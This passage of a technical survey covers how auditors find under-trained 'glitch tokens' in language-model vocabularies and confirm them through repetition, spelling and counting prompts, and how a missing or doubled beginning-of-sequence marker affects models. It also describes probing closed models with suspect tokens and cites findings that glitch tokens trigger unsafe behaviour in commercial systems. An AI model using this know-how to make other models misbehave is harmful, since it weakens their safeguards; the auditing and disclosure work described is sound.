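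Tied embeddings also require someone to choose the reference entries by hand, so the method isn't fully automatic. And they make a short row an unreliable sign of disuse. GPT-2's glitch tokens have long rows, so a search for short rows would miss them.

A bias term in the output layer, a single number that the model adds to each entry's score, can also weaken the cosine indicator. For an entry that is never the correct next token, the gradient of the bias is p_i, so training can suppress the entry partly through the bias instead of the row. GPT-J and Phi-2 have this term, so Land and Bartolo ranked the input rows of both models instead.

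In some models, including Google's Gemma models, where Land and Bartolo noticed it, all the output rows point in a similar direction. Adding the same vector to every row doesn't affect predictions, since it changes all the scores by the same amount, but it shrinks the cosine distances. Adding (20, 20) to the rows in the example above reduces the normal token's distance from 1 to 0.018 and the suspect's from 0.0008 to 0.00002. The suspect still ranks first, but a fixed threshold chosen on another model would flag both.

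Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the mean of all rows and removing the direction in which the rows vary most, but neither correction consistently helped. The counts below show how many of the top 2% of tokens under each indicator were confirmed.

| Model | Cosine distance | Cosine, mean subtracted | Cosine, main direction removed | Straight-line distance | Input-row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
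| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 3,310 | 2,889 | 3,052 | Not applicable |
| Command R+ | 75 | 79 | 74 | 83 | Not applicable |
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 | Not applicable |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 63 | 54 | 63 | 60 | 53 |

For Mistral, plain cosine distance found ten more tokens than input-row length, the measure Land and Bartolo recommend for models of its type. Both take almost no computation, so it makes sense to test the entries that either one ranks highly.

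An auditor should compare entries added after the original training with each other before comparing them with the rest of the vocabulary. For example, Rakuten 7B is a version of Mistral with extra Japanese entries and further training. Its new entries form a separate cluster in a plot of the indicators because their rows have a different training history.

### GlitchHunter: clusters of embeddings

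Other detectors look for glitch tokens, defined by behaviour, and most of them prompt the model as part of the search. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, observed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together among the input rows. That is what the training argument predicts, at least for those glitch tokens that are under-trained, since neglected rows end up in similar places. Their tool, GlitchHunter, works as follows:

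1. It links each entry to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones.
2. An algorithm called Leiden divides this network into many small clusters.
3. The tool prompts the model with a sample of 5% of each cluster and keeps the clusters in which it finds glitch tokens.
4. It repeats the process on the entries that remain, until the set stops shrinking.

The auditor needs the input rows and must be able to prompt the model. Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight models and compared it with a full search, which counts an entry as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. GlitchHunter's precision, the share of reported entries that were glitch tokens, was 99.44% on average. Its recall, the share of glitch tokens that it reported, was 63.20%. Averaging the times listed for each model gives about 83 minutes for GlitchHunter and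 365 for the full search.

The test compared the method with three weak alternatives: a random selection of half the vocabulary, a random selection that excluded common English words, and a simpler clustering method. It did not include row length or cosine distance. Randomly selecting half the vocabulary should catch half of all glitch tokens, but Li and colleagues report 39%. That is almost exactly what drawing with replacement would give, since some entries are drawn more than once and others are never drawn.

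### GlitchProber: internal activations

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that when Llama 2 7B reads a glitch token, it produces unusual patterns of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, and unusual values in the layers' feed-forward units. The differences were greatest in the later layers, from 19 to 31 of 32.

GlitchProber asks the model to repeat each entry in a random 10% of the vocabulary and labels the entry by whether the model succeeds. It records the model's internal values for these entries in selected layers and compresses them to 75 numbers per entry. It then uses these numbers to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds a boundary between two groups. The classifier judges each of the remaining entries from a single pass through the model, and the tool prompts the model again with each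 entry the classifier flags. The auditor needs full access to the model's internal values. A repair method is also based on these values.

In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison on five models, GlitchProber had an average recall of 64.47%, compared with 26.52% for GlitchHunter. GlitchProber took roughly an hour and a half per model, and GlitchHunter took nearly eight hours.

Both tools had a precision of 100%, but GlitchProber's procedure rules out false positives, because it reports an entry only after that entry has failed the task that defines a glitch token. Without the second round of prompting, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to about 0.52. With it, the average is 0.86 in the paper's abstract but 0.78 in the comparison with GlitchHunter, and only 0.78 is consistent with the reported precision and recall.

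### GlitchMiner: uncertain predictions

GlitchMiner searches for entries that make the model unsure what to write next. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat an entry, begin the answer for it, and measure the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. For four possible tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 (using natural logarithms). If all four are equally likely, it is 1.39.

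Measuring H for the whole vocabulary would take one pass through the model per entry. GlitchMiner instead measures it for one entry, the pivot, and uses the gradient to estimate it for the pivot's 32 nearest neighbours:

H(t) ≈ H(pivot) + ∇H · (e_t − e_pivot)

This straight-line estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the search considers only neighbouring entries. It tests the eight entries with the highest estimates by prompting the model, and the one with the highest measured entropy becomes the next pivot. The auditor needs the weights, the gradients and the model's full output probabilities. By default the search starts from the entry with the shortest input row, but a random start works about as well.

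Wu and colleagues used ten models to compare GlitchMiner with GlitchHunter and with Land and Bartolo's method, which they call Magikarp. They counted how many of each method's first 1,000 and 2,000 candidates failed three different repetition prompts.

| Model | Candidates | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,000 | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
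| Llama 2 7B | 2,000 | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,000 | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2,000 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of all ten | 1,000 | 40.9 | 553.9 | 612.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2,000 | 83.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner's average lead over Magikarp is 10.7% at 2,000 candidates. Llama 2 alone accounts for more than a third of that lead, and on several models the two methods are nearly level. Magikarp does very well here for a method that needs only a list of row lengths. Wu and colleagues describe it purely as a search for short rows. The test includes two Gemma 2 models, which have tied embeddings. If they also used length for these, they used the indicator that Land and Bartolo advise against for such models. They do, though, thank Sander Land for advice on how to measure the results. They left out GlitchProber because it needs labelled examples.

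GlitchHunter's very low counts are harder to interpret. It produces a set of clusters, so a count of the first 2,000 candidates doesn't suit it well.

High entropy is also an imperfect sign of a glitch token, because some glitch tokens make a model give the same wrong answer with confidence. For example, text-davinci-003 reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute". Such an entry would have low entropy and could come late in the search.

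### Decomposing the output matrix

In May 2026, Miyashita, in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposed a score that needs only the output rows and the tokenizer, with no prompts and no reference entries. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix of output rows as W = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are a new set of perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the rows extend along them. S holds the size of each axis, and U holds each entry's position along it. The Weighted Projection Score of entry *v* is

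WPS(v) = Σ_k S_k |U_vk|

Entries more than two standard deviations below the average count as suspects.

The product S_k U_vk is the coordinate of the entry's output row along axis *k*. The score adds up the absolute values of these coordinates, so it measures the row's length but not its direction. The suspect (2.9, 4.2) and the normal token (4, −3) from the earlier example would get nearly the same score. The method can work only where unused output rows stay short, and it would miss the long rows of rare entries in GPT-2.

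In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, unused rows are evidently short. The average score is 9.95, but the reserved entries at the end of the vocabulary score about 0.63. Many Chinese gambling advertisements score slightly higher, at about 0.87, as does " 植物百科通" (ID 137606), which users had already reported as a glitch token.

| Model | Entries below the threshold | Share of vocabulary | Lowest-scoring entries |
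|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9,819 | 4.88% | Reserved entries, then Chinese spam |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,543 | 2.17% | Single ASCII characters, control characters and undecodable entries |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5,885 | 3.87% | Thai, Arabic, Hebrew and Chinese fragments, reserved entries |

Miyashita did not measure precision or recall and left the comparison with other detectors to later work. Recovering one known glitch token is weak evidence for a list of 9,819 entries. Much of the Gemma list consists of what Miyashita takes to be redundant entries, which the round-trip test can identify more directly. The Qwen list includes the Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". These words are so common that they should occur in any Thai text, so either the tokenizer never produces these entries or the score is wrong about them. Running the tokenizer checks first would show which is true.

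### Why the detectors' scores can't be compared

No independent group appears among these tests. The developers of a detector ran every comparison in which that detector came out ahead.

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Main result | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-row length | Lack of training | Weights | 175 of OLMo's 191 confirmed tokens in the top 2% | Land and Bartolo |
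| GlitchHunter | Clusters of input rows | Weights, prompting | Recall 63.20% on eight models | Li and colleagues |
| GlitchHunter | Clusters of input rows | Weights, prompting | Recall 26.52% on five models | Zhang and colleagues |
| GlitchProber | Internal activations | Internal values, prompting, labelled sample | Recall 64.47% on five models | Zhang and colleagues |
| GlitchMiner | Uncertainty when repeating an entry | Weights, gradients, output probabilities | 980 of 2,000 candidates confirmed on average, against 886 for Magikarp | Wu and colleagues |
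| Weighted Projection Score | Size of output rows | Output rows | 2.17% to 4.88% of entries flagged, accuracy unknown | Miyashita |

The tests also define a glitch token differently, which affects the scores. On Llama 2 7B, GlitchHunter's recall was 65.03% when Li and colleagues tested it and 30.43% when Zhang and colleagues did. It found more glitch tokens in Zhang and colleagues' test, 1,955 compared with about 1,494, but its recall was lower because that test counted far more entries as glitch tokens.

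| Test on Llama 2 7B | An entry counts if the model | Entries tested | Entries that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Gives it a probability below 1% in all of three repetitive prompts | 639 with the shortest input rows | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Fails all of three repetition prompts | 2,000 chosen by GlitchMiner | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | Fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters | All 32,000 | About 2,300 |
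| Zhang and colleagues | Fails one repetition prompt | All 32,000 | 6,425 |

The model version also varies, since Land and Bartolo's prompts suit base models and the others used the chat version. The wording of the prompts probably explains why one repetition task caught more entries than three tasks that included repetition. Li and colleagues showed the model worked examples and began its answer, while Zhang and colleagues simply asked.

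Newer models show the same spread. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every entry of Llama 3.1 8B on repetition, spelling and length, and labelled 22,026 of them (17.17%) as glitch tokens. Language models often miscount the characters of ordinary words, so many of these entries may be well trained. Under this definition, a detector that proposes 2,000 candidates can't have a recall above about 9%, even if every candidate is correct. With their stricter test, Wu and colleagues found 1,164 cases among 2,000 candidates in the same model, which is a good hit rate (58%) but would be a poor recall if measured against the 22,026 entries labelled in *GlitchPatch*.

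For a small model, an auditor can avoid the problem by testing the whole vocabulary once and scoring each ranking against the results. The full test took Zhang and colleagues about 10 hours for Llama 2 7B on a machine with two A100 graphics processors, and 60 hours for a Gemma model with 256,000 entries.

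## Confirming suspects by prompting the model

A suspicious score in the weights doesn't show that the model mishandles an entry, so the auditor puts the entry into a prompt and tests whether the model can reproduce it. The results depend heavily on the prompt and pass mark. Less than 1% of a typical vocabulary fails one published test, while 12% to 20% fails another.

### The repetition test

Land and Bartolo designed a test that a normal entry passes easily. It consists of three prompts, each written so that the entry under test should almost certainly come next:

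- A text describes a device that copies its input exactly. It lists nineteen identical examples with the entry as both input and output, gives the input once more, and stops where the copy should begin.
- An assistant explains what phrases mean and begins each explanation by quoting the phrase. After an example with the made-up word "edslfkj", a user asks about the entry.
- A text announces one phrase repeated indefinitely and then repeats the entry several times.

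The model continues each prompt by three tokens at temperature 0. At each of these nine positions, the tester notes the probability of entry *i* and keeps the highest value:

P_i = max over prompts k and positions s of p(i | k, s)

The entry counts as under-trained if P_i is below 0.01. The prompts vary in quotation marks and spacing because an entry that starts with punctuation can merge with a quotation mark next to it, and the model may output a word without its leading space. An entry that fails one prompt for such a reason can still pass one of the other two.

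Suppose the highest probabilities in the three prompts are 0.0004, 0.03 and 0.002. P_i is then 0.03 and the entry passes, even though the model would have written something else every time. So the model can hardly output a confirmed entry, but an unconfirmed one may still cause trouble. The test also involves both of the entry's rows, since the model has to read the entry and then give it a high score, so a failure doesn't show which row is at fault.

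Land and Bartolo applied this test to the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary. Their results, which date from 2024, include the following.

| Model | Entries tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,540 | 462 | 0.36% |
| Command R | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |
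| Command R+ | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |

Typically, 5% to 50% of the candidates failed, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The counts also include unused special tokens if the tokenizer accepts their names as ordinary text, so part of the variation comes from how many spare entries a developer reserved. The count can also differ between models with the same vocabulary, as with Gemma 2B, which has about four times as many confirmed entries as Gemma 7B.

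### Repeating, spelling and counting

In 2024, Li and colleagues introduced a broader test in which the model has to repeat an entry, spell it with hyphens between the letters and count its characters. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (USENIX Security, 2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues developed these tasks into GlitchQuiz, a framework with more prompt variants.

In their October 2026 GlitchPatch study, Tang and colleagues ran the three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten open models. Each model had up to 64 tokens per answer, again at temperature 0. The repetition had to match the entry byte for byte, the spelling had to give the right characters in the right order, and the number had to be correct. An entry that failed any task counted as a glitch token.

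By this definition, glitch tokens make up between 11.86% (Qwen3.8 27B) and 19.50% (Mistral 7B) of a model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 of them, about forty times the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2%, but that can't account for much of this gap, because they found only 16 more cases when they tested OLMo's whole vocabulary. The difference must come mainly from the prompts used in the tests and how the answers are scored.

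### Why the figures differ

A model may not know how to spell even very common words, or how many letters they have, because it receives token IDs rather than letters. *The “spelling miracle”*, a forum post on GPT-3's spelling, gives the example of " mayonnaise", which reaches the model as the three numbers 743, 6415 and 786. The model can learn a token's spelling only from text that happens to reveal it, such as a hyphenated version or a spelling lesson.

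Li and colleagues' examples include ordinary words. GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", and Llama 2 7B counted seven characters in "Bitmap", which has six. Neither answer suggests that the word was missing from the training data.

In a sensitivity analysis, Tang and colleagues sorted the same results again under two narrower definitions, which shows how much each task contributes. The percentages below are their counts divided by the vocabulary size.

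| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
| All ten models together | 7.9% | 11.3% | 14.4% |

Of the 265,098 entries that failed at least one task, 146,079 (55%) failed the repetition task. Another 61,525 could be repeated but not spelled, and the remaining 57,494 failed only the counting task.

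Tang and colleagues argue that counting failures are evidence about the particular entry, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task. This pass rate shows that the models can usually count characters. But entries differ in length and in how often text spells them out, so a failure can be specific to an entry without the entry being under-trained. Model size also matters. Llama 3.1 8B has 5,447 entries that fail only the counting task, while the 70B version, with the same vocabulary, has 2,390. One would expect this difference if the task partly measures how well a model counts.

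The frequency of the flagged entries in ordinary text supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues searched three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations for the glitch tokens they had found in seven models. On average, these made up 3.39% of the tokens in one collection and a little over 2% in the other two. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that glitch tokens are a practical problem. It also means that many of the flagged entries can't be rare in the models' training text, unless that text is very different from these collections.

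Even without the spelling and counting tasks, 7% to 10% of the entries in each vocabulary fail, far more than in Land and Bartolo's test. One reason is that Land and Bartolo give the model many copies of the entry and three ways to succeed, while Tang and colleagues ask only once. Land and Bartolo also set a much lower pass mark. An entry passes their test if the model gives the correct copy a probability of 3%, but would almost always fail Tang and colleagues' test.

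The prompt's wording also affects the results, even between two repetition tests of the same model. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B with a prompt that included the start of the model's answer, and 14.9% of the entries failed (4,743 of 31,771), compared with 20.1% for the plain request that Zhang and colleagues used. Some of these failures probably occurred because the model misunderstood the request or added something to its answer.

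The tests also cover different entries. Fan and colleagues first excluded 229 entries in Llama 2's vocabulary: 3 special tokens, 2 that don't decode to text and 224 that the tokenizer never produces. Tang and colleagues evidently kept such entries, because their counts of normal and glitch tokens add up to the whole vocabulary. For a partial UTF-8 entry that doesn't decode to text, they ask the model to list and count the bytes. Few people would consider a wrong answer a fault.

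The broader label carries some information about behaviour. Tang and colleagues took 2,000 flagged entries from each of five models and asked the model to answer questions about named things, copy text and complete program code containing those entries. For 70.7% of the entries, the model failed at least one of these tasks. An auditor who wants to know which strings may cause errors can therefore use the three-task test, but shouldn't report its result as the share of the vocabulary that training missed. The strict repetition test is better for estimating that share, especially for entries that also look suspicious from their weights.

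### What the failures look like

Li and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from seven models into five symptoms. Three of them classified the answers independently and then resolved their disagreements. A statistical measure of their agreement was 0.90 out of 1. The last two columns show how often each symptom occurred among the failures on the repetition task.

| Symptom | Example | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 |
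|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | GPT-3.5 repeats "romatic" as "romantic" | 27.25% | 1.91% |
| Incapability | GPT-4 declines to repeat an offensive word | 0% | 0.98% |
| Hallucinatory completion | GPT-3.5 repeats " davidjl" as "justice" | 15.53% | 0.78% |
| Question repetition | text-davinci-003 answers "Assuming" with "You are asking me to repeat the string" | 27.48% | 23.90% |
| Random characters | Mistral 7B answers a short run of punctuation with "^^^^" | 29.74% | 72.43% |

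Some of these symptoms are better evidence of a fault in the entry than others. Replacing " davidjl" with "justice" suggests that the model has no usable representation of the string. Changing "romatic" to "romantic" looks more like correcting a typing error, and the refusal in the table shows that GPT-4 recognised the word.

The percentages also depend on the vocabulary. Li and colleagues use "random characters" only for entries without letters, and such entries make up 47.59% of GPT-4's glitch tokens but only 5.04% of Llama 2 7B's. The taxonomy doesn't distinguish between errors on the counting task, because every wrong number counts as a hallucinatory completion.

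Glitch tokens also led to longer answers. With no limit on length, answers averaged 198.56 tokens for glitch tokens and 59.34 for normal ones. In one case, text-davinci-003 responded to a string of question marks with an insult, as GPT-3 had when given "StreamerBot".

Newer and much larger models can show similar symptoms. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model with 685 billion parameters, to repeat "Azalera", it answered "saysay". When asked to repeat "ennettuna", it answered "abcabcabcabc". It also said that "ennettuna", which has nine letters, has a length of 2.

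### Testing closed models

When a model is available only through a website or programming interface, an auditor can't inspect its weights and usually can't read the probability of a particular token. The auditor therefore needs a list of candidate tokens from another source and has to judge each one by the model's written answer.

Land and Bartolo prompt the model to reformat a short piece of Python code with a list of "passwords", each containing a suspected token. They tell it to put every password on its own line and never change one, however strange it looks. Calling the strings passwords gives the model less reason to correct them. Some have a label in front, which helps identify the source of the token. The label also avoids starting the string with a space, because models often drop a space after a quotation mark, even when the token is normal.

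They found candidates for three developers' models in different ways:

| Models | Source of the candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Anthropic's published tokenizer for Claude 2, searched for long entries contained in even longer ones | Some candidates failed; none had an effect on the Claude 3 models |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Under-trained entries from open models that use the same OpenAI tokenizer | Models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them |
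| Mistral Medium and Large | Under-trained entries from Llama 2 and Mistral's open models | Medium failed on Llama 2's entries, Large on those of Mistral's open models |

The search in Claude 2's tokenizer was for leftover fragments, like "fe" in the toy vocabulary. One candidate was "TrileptonPatTuple", which is part of the longer entry "TrileptonPatTupleMC". According to notes in Anthropic's software, Claude 3's tokenizer had changed, so it would probably split the same strings into several ordinary tokens. Their lack of effect on Claude 3 is therefore not evidence that it had no glitch tokens.

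The candidates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included " ForCanBeConverted" and "$PostalCodesNL". The models either replaced such strings with others and then failed to distinguish the original from the wrong copy, or repeated themselves. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo had to search its vocabulary for new candidates. One of these, the character "頃", appeared to make the model stop generating text.

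The Mistral results were also evidence of the models' origins. An early version of Mistral Medium had leaked, and there were signs that its developers had built it on Llama 2 70B. The failures on Llama 2's entries fit that account. Mistral Large occasionally answered with the names of control tokens. Mistral later confirmed that these tokens were part of another of its models' tokenizers.

The overlap in glitch tokens between models with the same tokenizer varies widely. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and found 1,827 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of 65%. For Llama 2 7B and 13B, the overlap was only 34%.

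garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, has a ready-made version of the repetition test. Its list includes " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and other entries from GPT-2's vocabulary. A model with a different tokenizer will probably split these strings into familiar pieces and pass. Before using any list of this kind, the auditor should check that the model's tokenizer still has the strings as single entries.

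If the tokenizer isn't public, a small change to the text can serve as a control. Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. With a space before the name, the tokenizer split it into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. Without the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model wrote about curry dishes. If an answer changes this much when the meaning of the question stays the same, tokenization is a likely cause.

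### Do current closed models still have glitch tokens?

In GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues state that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they tested only open models. For GPT-6, they cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless repetition loop, and for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, they cite posts on the forum LessWrong.

Land and Bartolo saw repetition in older OpenAI models when the input contained an under-trained token. But language models can also repeat themselves on ordinary text, so repetition alone doesn't show that a glitch token caused it. A convincing report would name the vocabulary entry, reproduce the failure in several fresh conversations, and show that it disappears when the same characters are encoded as different tokens.

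The evidence is better for commercial models in general. According to *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, glitch tokens found in one model also cause unsafe behaviour in others, including commercial systems. Its researchers reported their findings to nine affected providers, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. But the paper appeared in August 2026, before GPT-6 was released, so it can't confirm the claim about that model.

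The newest closed models probably have some glitch tokens, since Land and Bartolo found under-trained entries in every open model they tested. But the evidence cited so far doesn't establish that any particular token causes a failure in GPT-6, or how many such tokens there are.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when an entry fails the test although the model has learned it. The common causes leave recognisable signs:

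| Cause | What the tester sees | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The entry occurs in training only as input, like the beginning-of-sequence marker | A very low output probability | Test its effect as input separately |
| The model strongly prefers one language | A translation instead of a copy | Check whether the answer has the right meaning |
| The model drops a leading space | The right word under a different token ID | Vary the spacing and compare the visible text |
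| The entry contains quotation marks or line breaks | A reply that the string is empty, as GPT-4 gave in one case | Use different marks around the entry |
| A safety rule applies to the word | A refusal | Count refusals separately |
| The tokenizer never produces the entry | A result for other tokens, or for an ID that users can't trigger | Run the round-trip test first |
| The task requires spelling or counting | A correct copy but the wrong letters or number | Report each task separately |

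Testing a few hundred common words with the same prompts shows how often these problems occur. If many of the words fail, the auditor should change the prompt before drawing conclusions about the suspects.

Misses are harder to notice because the entry passes the test. Land and Bartolo attribute these misses mainly to their own strict threshold and repetitive prompts. Nineteen examples may be enough for a model to copy a string that it would misread in a normal sentence. An auditor can look for such cases by using the entry once in an ordinary question and comparing the answer with the model's answer when the same text is split into different tokens.

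A fixed threshold can also give results that aren't comparable across models. Jamba often gave output probabilities unusually close to 1, and only 6 of its 1,280 candidates fell below 1%. Land and Bartolo suggest that its unusual architecture may be the reason, so its low count may not mean that it has fewer poorly learned entries than other models. Recording each candidate's probability, not just whether it fell below the threshold, lets the auditor see how many lie just above it.

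## Testing the beginning-of-sequence marker and other special tokens

The repetition test misclassifies tokens that the model reads but never has to predict. The main example is the beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS). Its input row is well trained, but its output row drifts like that of an unused entry because no text comes before the marker.

Jamba's weights show clear signs that its start marker was trained. Yet in the repetition test, Land and Bartolo measured a highest probability of about 10⁻⁸ for it, a millionth of their 1% pass mark. The test alone would therefore rank a well-trained token among the worst in the vocabulary.

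The asymmetry depends on how the developer prepared the training text. Some developers join many documents into one long sequence and use a single marker to end one document and begin the next. The model then learns to predict this marker after the last token of each document. Whether or not the model has learned to predict the marker, the more useful test is to remove or double it in the input and measure how well the model predicts the text that follows.

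### Attention sinks

BOS matters because of how attention works. At every position, each attention head in the model assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, and outputs the weighted sum of their value vectors. The weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute can't give every token zero weight. But it can keep its output small by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. A token that attracts attention in this way is called an attention sink.

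Suppose values are single numbers, and a head gives BOS (value 0.1) a weight of 0.90 and two other tokens (values 5 and −3) weights of 0.06 and 0.04. Its output is 0.09 + 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.27. If BOS is missing and the other scores stay the same, the two remaining weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the output rises to 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. The head now makes a large change to the text's representation instead of almost none.

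*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention head of this kind in Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and BOS has the smallest.

They also found that in Meta's Llama 3.1 models, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave BOS an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B.

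Two experiments from 2026 test whether the sink depends on BOS itself or on the first position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the token at position 16. A sink appeared at BOS's new position, but the first position kept one too. In Llama 2 7B, the sink rate at the first position fell only from 0.932 to 0.918.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed BOS altogether and counted the heads that gave the first position a weight above 0.3:

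| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | From the third layer on, with BOS | From the third layer on, without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 95.39% | 95.35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 91.53% | 90.85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.14% | 89.78% | 96.71% | 96.69% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 87.91% | 1.92% |

The Llama models rebuild the sink within two layers from whatever token comes first, but Mistral's sink depends almost entirely on BOS. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's dependence to its sliding attention window, which prevents later parts of a long text from attending directly to the first token during training, but they leave a detailed test to later work.

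### How sinks form and what they are for

Peng and colleagues explain how a model can recognise the first position without BOS. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. At later positions, the head averages several different value vectors, and they partly cancel out. In a simplified model, all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity *a* to a common axis. If a head gives token *i* the weight p_i, the expected squared length of its output is

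a² + (1 − a²) Σ_i p_i²

At the first position the only weight is 1, so the result is 1. With *a* = 0.5 and equal weights on ten tokens, it is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. The output is therefore longer at the first position than at later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the length measured after the first layer's attention is 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 64 tokens later. The feed-forward units then amplify this difference into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text, which later heads can easily detect.

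Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations can become too similar to be useful. The researchers derive an upper limit on how strongly a change in one token can affect another by the last layer. To calculate it, they multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, then add the results for all paths. Any weight that goes to the sink is missing from these products, so a strong sink limits how far the change can spread.

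To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". This affected the other tokens' representations much more when BOS was missing. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on sequences of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with 128-token sequences but were common with longer ones, as the over-mixing account predicts.

The evidence that models need sinks is weaker. Peng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Gated Attention, a design that can reduce a head's output directly. Only 0.51% of its heads formed a sink, yet it averaged 54.55 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 52.26 for the ordinary design at the same learning rate. Models apparently benefit from being able to switch heads off, and a sink is only one way to do that. The survey in *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites an analysis that argues the sink encodes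 global information that affects the output, rather than being an empty resting place.

### A missing or doubled BOS

Peng and colleagues measured the loss on 1,024 educational web texts, each cut to at most 64 tokens, and excluded the markers' positions from the average.

| Model | BOS once | BOS missing | BOS twice | BOS eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.66 | 2.79 | 2.68 | 2.93 |
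| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.22 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 3.92 |

Raising the loss by *d* multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^−d. For the 8B model, a missing BOS lowers this probability by about 12% and a doubled one by about 2%. Mistral 7B v0.3 predicted the same texts slightly better without BOS (a loss of 2.39) than with it (2.44). These figures may not hold for longer inputs, because Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B the difference between representations with and without BOS grew with prompt length.

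A missing BOS can also ruin a model's predictions. Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models with different uses of the marker and then tested each with and without it:

| Use of the marker in training | Loss with marker | Loss without marker | Heads with a sink, without marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only as a boundary between documents | 2.69 | 2.70 | 65.15% |
| Before each document, with attention limited to that document | 2.67 | 2.68 | 50.24% |
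| Always first in the sequence and visible to every token | 2.69 | 7.56 | 0.05% |

In the last case, the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 130. The model had learned to build its sink only from BOS. Mistral also loses its sink without BOS but predicts short texts no worse, so losing the sink doesn't always make predictions worse.

An auditor should check the token IDs before measuring any losses. A doubled marker usually means that two programs have each added one: the chat template, which arranges the messages into a single input, and the tokenizer. If BOS has the ID 1 and the text becomes 57 and 80, the possible results look like this:

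| Final input | Meaning | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 57, 80 | Correct for a model trained with BOS | Compare with the developer's reference code |
| 57, 80 | BOS is missing | The first ID is not the BOS ID |
| 1, 1, 57, 80 | BOS is doubled | The first two IDs are both the BOS ID |

The check has to use the final input, after every program has processed it. The tester also has to know whether the developer trained the model with BOS. Some model families, such as Qwen and Pythia, don't use it, so their inputs are correct without it.

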